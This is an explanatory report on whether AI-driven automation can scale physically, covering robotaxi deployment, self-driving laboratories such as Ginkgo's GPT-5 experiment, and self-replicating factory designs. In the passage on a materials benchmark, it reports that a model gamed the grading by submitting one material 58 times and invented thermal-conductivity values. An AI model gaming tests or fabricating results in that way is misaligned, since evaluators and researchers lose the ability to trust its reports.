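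Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, which also included Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such pause of the year. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and a set of corrections, but the cars still drove into construction zones afterwards. The ban will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

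The human crash rates in Waymo's analysis exclude freeways, so the 82% figure does not compare its cars with human drivers on them. Construction closures are also an example of a rare event, and each has its own arrangement of cones, lorries and workers. If a person drove into a closure, the mistake would be one driver's, but Waymo's cars share their software, so the regulator had reason to restrict all of them at once. A successful correction can also reach every car.

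Waymo's service continued on ordinary streets. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that it provided more than half a million rides a week in November.

### Tesla and Baidu

Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a person supervising each. The Austin fleet did not appear to be running without supervision until August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla's total unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

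On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven ten million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not make clear whether the total includes supervised driving. If the total excludes it, the fleet's weekly distance has grown about sevenfold since the summer. A crowd-sourced tracker lists more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in most states. The fleet includes the two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and was due to start carrying passengers in Miami on 10 December.

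Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million autonomous miles, so Tesla has moved much faster from its first rides, though it already had years of experience with driver-assistance software in customers' cars. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls the attempt to turn such software into a driverless system a "false summit". Waymo is criticising a competitor, but it has a point, because software can seem nearly finished while a person is still there to catch one mistake in ten thousand. Ten million driverless miles would be enough to compare injury crashes with the human rate, but not yet enough to compare serious injuries. Outsiders cannot make either comparison because Tesla has not published its driverless mileage in the way that Waymo has.

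Baidu's Apollo Go, one of the main Chinese services, had reached 30 cities by October. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and more than 390 million in total. The quarterly figure is about 1.6 million miles a week, well under half of Waymo's distance. Fully driverless orders in Shenzhen grew by about 170% in one quarter, and Baidu doubled its fleet in Dubai. *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Baidu is starting again with safety staff in its London cars and aims to remove them during 2027 if regulators agree.

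Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as human drivers', according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The claim is plausible for minor crashes. Proving it for deaths, using the US death rate for comparison, would take about 2.75 billion miles without a fatal crash, more than ten times as far as Apollo Go has driven.

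### The people who keep driverless cars running

A driverless taxi still uses human labour, though much less than an ordinary one. When a Waymo car cannot work out what to do, it requests advice from a remote assistant, which it can reject. The assistant does not steer the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the only detailed staffing figure from a large operator. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

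*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven American companies the senator questioned refused to say how often their cars request help. Waymo's seventy assistants, working around the clock, provide 11,760 hours a week, and the company was giving 400,000 rides a week, so they could spend an average of no more than 1.8 minutes on each ride. That is too little time for people to be secretly driving the cars, but enough for three half-minute requests per ride, so requests may still be common.

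Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but the company said they had never done so outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Human help can also introduce errors. In one case examined by US accident investigators, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

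The 70 assistants do not include the people who clean, charge and repair the cars at depots, or those who drive around a new city to map it before the service opens. Mapping is mostly needed for expansion, but depot work grows with the fleet. If each car needed half an hour of attention a day, an illustrative guess, 3,000 cars would take about 190 eight-hour shifts. Remote assistance takes another 210, for a total of 400 a day. Human drivers, at two shifts per car, would work 6,000. On these assumptions, automation removes about 93% of the labour, close to the 95% to 99% that Lee expects machines to take over in industry.

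### Is physical deployment always slow?

Lee bases his expectation that robots will spread slowly largely on self-driving cars and on Starship, a company whose small robots deliver food along pavements. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where these robots, essentially boxes on wheels that travel at four miles per hour, were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee says he is not sure exactly why, but he suspects a combination of the engineering needed to make them reliable and easy to repair, the labour needed to maintain them, and thin profits.

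From these cases he infers that things in the physical world take longer than people expect, even once the technology works. He estimates 10 to 20 years from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to a hundred million or a billion affordable robots. Waymo's growth since 2023 gives this some support:

| Date | Rides per week | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
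| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 months |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | About 15 months |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 | About 28 months |

In 2025 eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* extended the early trend to project a million rides a week by early 2026. Waymo reached less than half of that. The last doubling time is uncertain because Waymo publishes only rounded minimum figures, but even 600,000 rides a week in November would imply about 15 months. Miles driven grew faster. Waymo (2024) reported 22 million driverless miles by June 2024, and the total was 96 million a year later, according to EVMagz. The cars drove about 74 million miles in that year and 175 million in the next. That is rapid growth for a transport company, but a forecast based on the early five-month doubling in rides would have been far too high, which is a reason for caution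 about the similar trend in humanoid shipments.

One reply to Lee is that driving is a special case because it has to be so safe. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association said that people had expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting human drivers' safety record, according to the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. A car at speed cannot simply stop when it meets a situation it can't handle, and its mistakes can kill strangers, whereas a factory can put a fence around a robot and let it stop.

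Factory robots can be tested much faster than self-driving cars. Confirming 99.99% reliability takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Agibot's tablet-loading robot completes a cycle in about 20 seconds, so a single robot could make that many attempts in a week. A car company could not confirm its death rate that quickly, however good its software. This is a good reason to expect faster deployment in factories, although a factory has many different tasks to test, and some mistakes there are expensive enough that companies would again have to measure very rare failures.

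Starship's experience counts against this reply, because its robots are light, slow and pose little danger, yet they still spread slowly. If Lee is right about the causes, the obstacle was money. Saving a few dollars on a lunch delivery doesn't cover much maintenance, but the earnings from a robot that helped to relieve a shortage of AI chips could cover a lot. Starship's experience therefore applies best to low-value work.

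Cotra instead replies that the main obstacle for self-driving cars was weak AI. The history before 2020 mostly supports her. Cars already had working steering, brakes and cameras, but they lacked software that could use them safely. AI and the tools for training it have improved since then. In November Baidu introduced a model that simulates road environments for training its robotaxis, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Simulation lets engineers train robotaxis on road closures repeatedly without waiting to encounter one, provided that the simulated closures resemble real ones.

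Her explanation works less well after 2020. Waymo by then had software good enough to carry passengers without a driver, but nearly six years later it had only 3,000 cars. Carmakers build tens of millions of vehicles a year, so a lack of factories is unlikely to explain the small fleet. Lee points to regulatory approval as well as manufacturing, and Waymo also had to map new cities, equip cars with expensive sensors and deal with failures such as those in construction zones. Better AI could shorten some of these steps. A system that understood what a closure was for would need fewer examples of closures and might not need a detailed map. But the freeway ban came after Waymo had known about the problem for six months and had tried to correct it, so its cars were not yet using AI that good in November 2026.

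Robots in AI production would face a different mix of these delays. A chip company owns its site and can decide which robots to allow there, so it would not need permission city by city. Lee's inference is more persuasive for the scattered outdoor jobs he mentions elsewhere in the debate, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables, where a robot would work in public and conditions would differ slightly each time.

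## Whether AI can run a laboratory

Like a chip company, a laboratory controls its own site, so it can arrange the room around its machines. Laboratories also matter to the chip technology loop, because someone has to test AI's ideas for better chips and chip-making processes. If AI could both plan and run the experiments, that loop would need fewer people.

In a closed-loop or "self-driving" laboratory, a model proposes an experiment, machines carry it out, and the model uses the measurements to propose the next experiment. Many of the machines are either liquid handlers, which move precise amounts of liquid between containers, or instruments that measure the results. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) traces the idea back to statistical methods for planning experiments from the 1940s, and argues that recent work has improved the systems' reasoning while neglecting the physical side.

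### Who does each step

| Step | Who does it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose the experiment | AI, within limits that people set |
| Write the protocol | Mostly people, though AI can write instructions for some robots |
| Prepare samples | People make and load the stock materials, and fixed machines measure and mix them |
| Run the instruments | Fixed machines |
| Notice faults | Software and AI catch some, and people deal with most jams and spills |
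| Interpret the results | AI, with people checking important findings |
| Maintain the equipment | People |

At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026), a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks turning an idea into a protocol that a robot can follow. The laboratory's AutoLabs agent now does this quickly, but so far only for one model of robot, which the laboratory uses to study battery materials.

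AI has become fairly good at interpreting results. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, 2026) describes an agent that chose which measurements to make, read the chemical data, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants. Chemists confirmed its readings, and a conventional analysis program produced the same ranking. AI can also correct some faults. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent adjusted a process to reach a target contact angle, the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. It found and fixed a measurement failure partway through, but the final angle was just outside the target range.

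Physical faults are harder. Robots at the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, mix and bake powders all night, but they cannot always recover from a jammed rack or a spilled sample. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a graduate student then gets an alert and can log in from bed to try to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras.

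Mistakes in a laboratory can also do more harm than mistakes in text. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an incorrect command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. Liu and colleagues therefore had software authorise and check any operation that would change the state of the laboratory.

### Coscientist and the A-Lab

Coscientist, a 2023 system built on OpenAI's GPT-4, searched the internet and technical documents, wrote code and used it to run chemistry equipment. Its tasks included a palladium-catalysed cross-coupling, a standard way to join two carbon-based molecules, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Such systems work within a narrow, prepared setup. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that they automate parts of the experimental loop but do not amount to "an unattended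 general scientist". It also cites a 2025 study in which models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

The same year, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) made a much larger claim, that the A-Lab had produced dozens of new compounds in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the set of peaks that a crystal produces when it scatters X-rays. If the product was wrong, the system tried another recipe.

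Outside chemists disputed whether the compounds had been identified correctly and whether they were new. Leeman and colleagues questioned whether automated analysis of the patterns was reliable, and noted that the analysis had neglected disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Software that considers only ordered structures can mistake a known disordered compound for a new ordered one.

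The A-Lab team published an *Author Correction* in 2026. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the original conclusion was correct for 36 of the 40 claimed successes and that the other four were inconclusive. That leaves 36 compounds from 57 targets, a success rate of 63%. The team also narrowed its claim of novelty to materials that were new to the platform that had predicted them, and removed the word "novel" from the paper's title. The robots' work therefore held up better than the claim of discovery, which also depended on knowing whether anyone had made the compounds before, a separate skill that needs no robots.

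### One plate through Ginkgo's laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a larger and better documented experiment in February 2026. They used GPT-5, a model from August 2025, to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins in a liquid extracted from broken-up bacteria, so nobody has to keep living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the cycle, which ran on plastic plates with 384 small wells:

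1. GPT-5 chose 78 recipes for a plate, with four copies of each, and wrote them into a data file.
2. Software checked that the laboratory could carry out the design. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the file into machine instructions, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written. People loaded the plates and reagents.
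4. Machines filled each well with 20 microlitres of liquid: 2 of base buffer, 11 for the ingredients that GPT-5 could vary, 2 of DNA and 5 of cell extract.
5. The plate went into an incubator at 30°C, usually for 20 hours.
6. A plate reader measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so more light meant more protein.
7. The results went back to GPT-5, which wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next plates.

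The team repeated this over six rounds in six months. People changed a good deal along the way:

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results, and staff reformulated some reagents |
| 1 | 32 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Some of the extra reagents that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | Better DNA and cell extract, internet access, analysis tools and a paper describing the best published recipe |
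| 4 | 62 | Little apart from more results |
| 5 | 128 | A rubric for grading GPT-5's reasoning |

In round 0, GPT-5 flagged in its notebook that results from identical wells varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff had to find the remedy. They traced the problem to reagents that dispensed badly or formed solids, tested replacements by hand, and reduced the typical variation to 17%.

Only two of the 480 plates had seriously flawed designs. In one, GPT-5 wrongly converted nanolitres to microlitres, so the machines filled every well with only glucose and ribose.

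### How much of the saving came from AI

The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published method, which cost $698 a gram. The recipe produced 27% more protein per litre and cost about 23% less per litre.

AI was responsible for only part of this saving. The published costs imply that more than 80% of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, and those two amounts were set by Ginkgo's standard recipe, not by GPT-5. GPT-5 helped find ingredients that kept the yield high in the thinner mixture, but staff had also improved the extract and the DNA. Performance improved most in round 3, when so many things changed at once that nobody can say how much each helped. The recipe's cost figure is also based on tests in small tubes, which people handled manually.

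Even so, GPT-5 did more than try combinations at random. Before it saw the rival paper, it had suggested several of the cheaper ingredients behind that paper's savings. But the results carried over only partly to other proteins. When the team tried one of the best recipes on twelve of them, a standard test could detect only six.

### Newer laboratories, and what they are short of

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science, which implies that faster laboratories would bring faster progress. However, Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds automated laboratories, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by the number of experiments. Lila Sciences says it has run hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments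 in a closed loop, where results inform later experiments. It also says in its own case study that it developed an experimental cancer therapy for about 1% of the cost of the leading effort.

Periodic Labs has some evidence for Beam's side. The company, co-founded by Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, raised $300 million in 2025 to build an AI scientist with its own laboratory. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) reports that soon after the first small laboratory was running, the company's scientists said they could not make sense of so much data. In September 2026 Periodic released Neon, a model trained on its laboratory data to read X-ray diffraction patterns, the task at the centre of the A-Lab dispute. Neon outperformed GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark.

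Fedus nevertheless thinks that experiments are essential. He argues that published results are a poor substitute because papers leave out important details, two groups can get different results from the same experiment, and almost nobody publishes failures. A company with its own laboratory can record all of this.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. Under the plan quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robot Lab* (2025), a team of researchers would oversee robots making and testing hundreds of materials a day. The A-Lab's 2023 run covered between three and four target materials a day, so even 200 a day would be about 60 times as many.

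### What the lack of hands prevents

Ginkgo's machines do not need dexterity because nearly everything they handle is in plates of one standard size. Each cart holds a single instrument and a robotic arm that passes plates to it, and a track carries the plates between carts. A person has to handle anything that does not come in a plate. To make the cell extract, for example, someone has to grow bacteria in five-litre vessels, wash them three times, freeze them in liquid nitrogen and later break them open. *LabEvolver* (2026) finds the same restriction across the field, where existing systems typically need structured interfaces and rigid layouts.

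AI's lack of hands limits the variety of experiments it can run more than their speed. The A-Lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million a week. But a new kind of experiment may require someone to rearrange the machines or do part of the work by hand. Jason Kelly, who runs Ginkgo, says his laboratory is roughly where Waymo's cars were five years ago. Waymo's driverless service was then open to the public in only one city.

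An automated laboratory needs few people to do the work its machines cannot. The Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley studies the gut microbes of cattle with a $1 million automated system, one automation engineer and one microbiologist. Smith and colleagues report that reagents and supplies, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of such experiments. General-purpose robots would make laboratories more flexible, but a laboratory does not have to wait for these robots if it can hire a few technicians.

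### The time that experiments take

Better hands would not make bacteria grow or metals age any faster. If a project needs n rounds, each with p hours of planning, h hours of handling and w hours of waiting for nature, it takes

n × (p + h + w)

hours. AI can reduce p and robots can reduce h, but the project still takes at least n × w.

Ginkgo's project took six months, far longer than that minimum. Its six rounds of 20 hours add up to only five days of incubation. With enough incubators and no other delays, the same rounds could have gone about 36 times as fast. AI and automation could still save most of the time this kind of work takes.

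More equipment can also reduce the number of rounds. Suppose the best of N options lies somewhere in an orderly range, and a laboratory can run k tests at once. In the ideal case, each round narrows the range by a factor of k, so the search takes

log N / log k

rounds. To search a million options, a laboratory that runs ten tests at a time needs six rounds, and one that runs 1,000 at a time needs two. The table counts only the waiting.

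| Wait per round | Six rounds of 10 tests | Two rounds of 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20 hours | 5 days | 40 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 250 days | 83 days |

The larger laboratory finishes three times as fast but runs 2,000 tests instead of 60. Parallel testing is thus an inefficient way to save time, and it can't reduce the wait below the time one round takes.

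The last row is a hypothetical ageing test, the kind that shows whether a part will survive years of use. Engineers already shorten such tests by heating the part. Under the standard Arrhenius model, a failure that depends on temperature happens faster at the test temperature by a factor of

exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here E is the energy barrier to the failure, k is now Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures in use and in the test, in kelvin. For a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, heating a part from 55°C to 125°C speeds up ageing about 78 times, so 1,000 hours of testing represent nearly nine years of use. More heat would save more time, but it could cause failures that never happen in normal use. AI might predict failures from earlier signs, but someone would have to check those predictions against parts that had aged for longer.

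A computer can often check a proposed solution to a mathematical problem as soon as AI produces it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biology, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. AI's rapid progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will advance in fields that depend on experiments.

### Choosing better and simulating more

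The remaining way to save time is to run fewer experiments. A planner can score each possible experiment by a rule of the form

expected benefit + η × information gained − λ × cost − κ × risk

and run the one with the highest score. The weights η, λ and κ express how much the planner values learning compared with saving money and avoiding danger. A better model of the world improves the estimates, so the planner wastes fewer trials.

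Language models seem to help run laboratories. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a robot that mixed dyes to match a target colour spectrum, completing 48 unattended cycles in each of six campaigns. A language model reached the target in fewer cycles than Bayesian optimisation, the usual statistical method. The agent in *La Agente Óptima* needed substantially less starting material than a human-directed campaign.

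But Ginkgo's experiment suggests that judgement is still a weak substitute for testing. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs. The best recipes came from designs with low scores as well as high ones, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. At least in this case, the scores did not reliably predict which experiments were worth running.

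Simulation is strongest at predicting which materials could exist and much weaker at showing how to make them. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that predictions now outpace synthesis by orders of magnitude, and that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery. Chemists had made about 2% of the more than 50,000 compounds proposed by large computational surveys, according to a critique cited in *Beyond Structure* (2026). Some of the rest may be compounds that nobody has tried to make.

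Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether AI models can find new materials and work out how to make them. Seven models searched for insulating materials that conduct heat well, which matter for AI chips, and used simulation to check each candidate's stability and properties. They found more than 500 previously unknown ones. The models also had to write a recipe for making a thin film of each material, but a grader calibrated by human experts judged only one recipe plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that recipe, though 65 of its 80 recipes (81%) were critically flawed, as were 96% of Claude Opus 5's.

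Some of the models also cheated. Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing larger blocks of the same crystal, and in another run it invented values for thermal conductivity. An outside check caught the invented values by recalculating them. Laboratory tests would also catch such errors, but each attempt would take hours and often cost hundreds of dollars.

The benchmark does not include the GPT-6 models, which may write better recipes. If Fedus is right that the main problem is missing data on failed experiments, laboratories that record their failures could also improve the recipes considerably. AI would then need fewer trials for each new material, but only after learning from many earlier trials.

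### Which experiments matter for self-improvement

Much of the best evidence about automated laboratories concerns biology, which has little bearing on whether AI can improve itself. Cheaper proteins and new cancer drugs would help people but would not produce more computing power. At most, AI companies learn from such projects how to connect their models to laboratory equipment. Battery research is somewhat more relevant, because a growing AI industry needs electricity.

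The most important experiments for the chip technology loop concern new materials and the processes that put them on chips. Heat in semiconductors was one of Periodic Labs' first subjects, according to Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*. The materials in Discovered Materials' benchmark are meant for the same problem. Chips waste much of their energy moving data between memory and processor. Stacking the two would shorten the distance, but the insulation between the layers traps heat. Discovered Materials estimates that solving this would make AI chips 10 to 100 times as energy-efficient per bit.

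Today's automated laboratories are not well suited to this work. Ginkgo's machines handle liquids in plates and the A-Lab bakes powders, but a chip needs a thin, even film that sticks to the layers around it. Discovered Materials is now trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe. If it succeeds, a chipmaker will still have to run test wafers to see whether the film works in a production process.

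## Whether machines can make the machines that make them

Even a robot that could do every job in a chip factory would need other factories to supply its parts. Its joints contain motors, and a motor contains copper wire, insulation, bearings and thin layers of silicon steel. Presses, winding machines and grinders make those parts. These machines also contain motors and bearings, along with hardened steel, electronics and components that only other machine tools can cut. If the list of machines needed never ended, no automated industry could make all its own equipment.

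The computer scientist Michael Arbib called this the "fixed point problem of components", according to *More Recent Developments*, a history of research on self-reproducing machines. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) gives a condition for the list to end. Suppose a factory contains n kinds of part, and making each kind takes equipment with an average of m kinds that are not yet on the list. Those new kinds need equipment too, and so on. If m is below 1, the full list has

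n × (1 + m + m² + …) = n / (1 − m)

kinds of part. A list that starts with 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if m is 0.5 and to 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. In real industry m falls as the list grows, because a robot and a lathe can use the same bearings.

Existing industry shows that the list does end. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the engineer George Friedman, who called the factories of the United States "an existence proof" because together they can make more factories. But people run those factories. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes its whole structure is self-replicating even if people control it. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the system could work without people.

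### How crude tools made precise ones

People could make the first precise machine without precise parts because some methods produce a result more accurate than the tools used. To make a flat metal plate without a flat one to copy, a worker starts with three rough plates. The worker puts dye on one, presses it against another, scrapes away the high spots where the dye rubs off, and repeats this with every pair.

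Two plates can fit together perfectly even if one bulges and the other is hollow. A third plate rules this out. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three bulges, with a hollow counted as negative. If every pair fits, then a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0, which is possible only if all three are zero. (The worker also turns the plates against each other to remove twists.)

Screws improved in a similar way. A lathe cuts a screw by using another screw to move the cutting tool. Around 1800, Henry Maudslay and other English engineers learned to average out the errors in the lathe's screw, so the new screw was more accurate. They could then install the new screw in the lathe and cut even more accurate ones.

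In 1981 the roboticist Charles Rosen suggested building a growing system of robots in the same way, starting with simple machines that made parts for better ones. Freitas and Merkle report that he never got funding. The original process took generations, partly because people had to invent each improvement. An automated industry could start with that knowledge, but it would still have to make each set of tools before using it to make the next.

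### Closure and the import rule

Closure is the share of its own needs that a production system can supply. Engineers assess it separately for each kind of need:

| Kind of closure | Question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Can the system obtain and refine every substance it needs? | No source of copper |
| Parts | Can it make and assemble every component? | Chips from another factory |
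| Energy | Can it generate enough power in the right form? | Electricity from someone else's plant |
| Information | Can it plan and control all the work? | People steering the robots |

A factory system that reproduces itself also has to make enough of everything, and make it fast enough. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars, making nearly all the car parts itself. But cars can't build a car factory, so to reproduce itself, River Rouge would also have had to make its own furnaces, presses and machine tools.

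Let c be closure by mass. Each tonne of new plant then needs 1 − c tonnes of imports, so each imported tonne supports

1 / (1 − c)

tonnes of new plant. On Earth, "imports" can mean anything that the automated system buys from factories run by people.

| Closure by mass | New plant per imported tonne |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes |
| 100% | No limit from imports |

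This is the same formula as the ceiling in Amdahl's law, with imports in place of the work that machines can't speed up. Raising closure from 90% to 99% makes imports go ten times as far, but that is a one-time gain. If a plant with 99% closure receives ten tonnes of imports a year, it can add 1,000 tonnes of equipment a year, however large it already is. A plant of size K with closure c that grows at a rate g needs (1 − c) × g × K tonnes of imports a year, so if c stays the same, the plant cannot grow faster than its supply of imports in the long run.

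Mass is also a poor guide to which parts will be scarce. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) points out that surplus steel cannot replace missing actuators or electronics. The rule therefore has to hold for each kind of part separately. Friedman noted that chips are a poor choice for early self-replication because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of machinery. They are also light enough to import easily, at least while the plant is small. Humanoid makers are already limited by one kind of part, reducers.

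### The lunar factory of 1980

The most detailed designs for self-replicating factories come from space research, because transport to the Moon is so expensive that closure matters more there than anywhere on Earth. In 1979 NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, said that engineers could develop a nearly self-replicating machine in "a decade or so". The next year, four participants in a ten-week summer study in Santa Clara, California, formed their own team to design one.

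Their factory would grow from a 100-tonne "seed" as follows:

1. Robots unpack the seed and put up a temporary solar array.
2. Five paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight and cast it into basalt slabs for the floor.
3. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory.
4. A chemical plant separates the soil into metals and other materials.
5. Casting machines and lasers turn these into parts, and a separate plant makes electronics.
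6. Other robots assemble the parts into machines and install them at the factory's edge, under a growing roof of solar cells.

After a year of unpacking, the factory would make 100 tonnes a year of the same kinds of machines it contained. No single machine could copy itself, but together they could make more of every kind. The team's estimates of the factory's power needs ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, a 24-fold difference that shows how rough the design was.

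Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. Let O be an element's share of the finished machinery, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which they assumed to be 93%. Each kilogram of machinery then requires

R = O / (E × I)

kilograms of soil to supply that element. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so machinery that is 10% aluminium needs only about 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram. But the soil contains just 14 parts per million of copper, so machinery that is 1% copper needs about 750. Since the plant can extract every element from the same soil, the scarcest one sets the total.

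| Mix of materials | Elements | Soil per kilogram at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| US industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

On paper, the factory reaches 100% closure in materials. All three mixes reach more than 90% with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, so Freitas and Zachary suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10%. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", and the likely ones here were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

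The calculation's main weakness is that it covers elements but not parts. Lunar soil is about 20% silicon, so the calculation counts silicon for chips as available, but it leaves out the difficulty of making chips from it. The design set aside about seven tonnes of equipment for electronics. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery puts the cost of a modern chip plant at around $10 billion and rules one out for a self-replicating system. The NASA team itself said that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

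NASA's new leadership did not fund the next stage, and in 1983 Frosch wrote that he knew of no one working seriously on the idea.

### Starting with worse machines

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, proposed starting with less equipment, in a set that could not fully copy itself. Rockets would land at least 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years, beginning with about 7.7 tonnes of machines. These would make cruder machines, comparable to those of the 1700s, which would then make better ones.

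| Generation | What the lunar plant can make | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines |
| 2 | The same, in larger amounts | Electronics boxes |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, crude electronic parts | Electronics boxes |
| 3 | Circuit boards and 90% of its electronics | Chips |
| 4 | Lithography machines and 95% of its electronics | The remaining 5% |
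| 5 | Its own chips and 99% of its electronics | The remaining 1% |
| 6 | Everything | None |

The plan lands 12 tonnes and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. If the plant runs at full speed throughout, the plan needs 41 tonnes from Earth and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

The plan also illustrates the import rule. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of the first set, so a plant that made everything else would have 95% closure. But when Metzger and colleagues modeled a plant that imported its electronics, or only its chips, the mass that rockets had to deliver grew exponentially. They concluded that the plant needed full closure.

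Speed was the other problem. In the main version of the model, the first set's eight 3D printers make four kilograms of parts an hour and have enough sunlight to run 70% of the time. They would take almost four months to print the set's own weight. Commercial printers of the time were about a fifth as fast, so they would take 19 months. The second generation would also be 2.5 times as heavy because of its poor alloys, so printing it at the commercial speed would take about four years. Metzger and colleagues suggested casting many of the parts in moulds, which is much faster.

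The least convincing step is the fourth generation. Metzger and colleagues expected that, after another couple of decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth. But these machines are hard to build even on Earth, and the EUV machines that make the most advanced chips would be the hardest equipment of all to replace. A lunar plant could use much cruder chips, but an industry that exists to run AI would gain little from them.

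The plan also depends on people on Earth to steer the early robots by remote control. The number of operators would grow with the number of robots until the machines could work alone. The cost estimate leaves out the expense of employing these operators and developing the technology.

### What engineers have built

Researchers have built robots that copy themselves, but only from ready-made parts. In 2005 Victor Zykov and colleagues demonstrated a robot made of a few motorised cubes that built a copy of itself by stacking more of the same cubes. *Robotic Budding* (2026) continues this work with modular robots of more varied shapes. Such experiments test assembly, which is a small part of self-replication if the supplied parts already contain motors and chips. In an extreme example from NASA's study, a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

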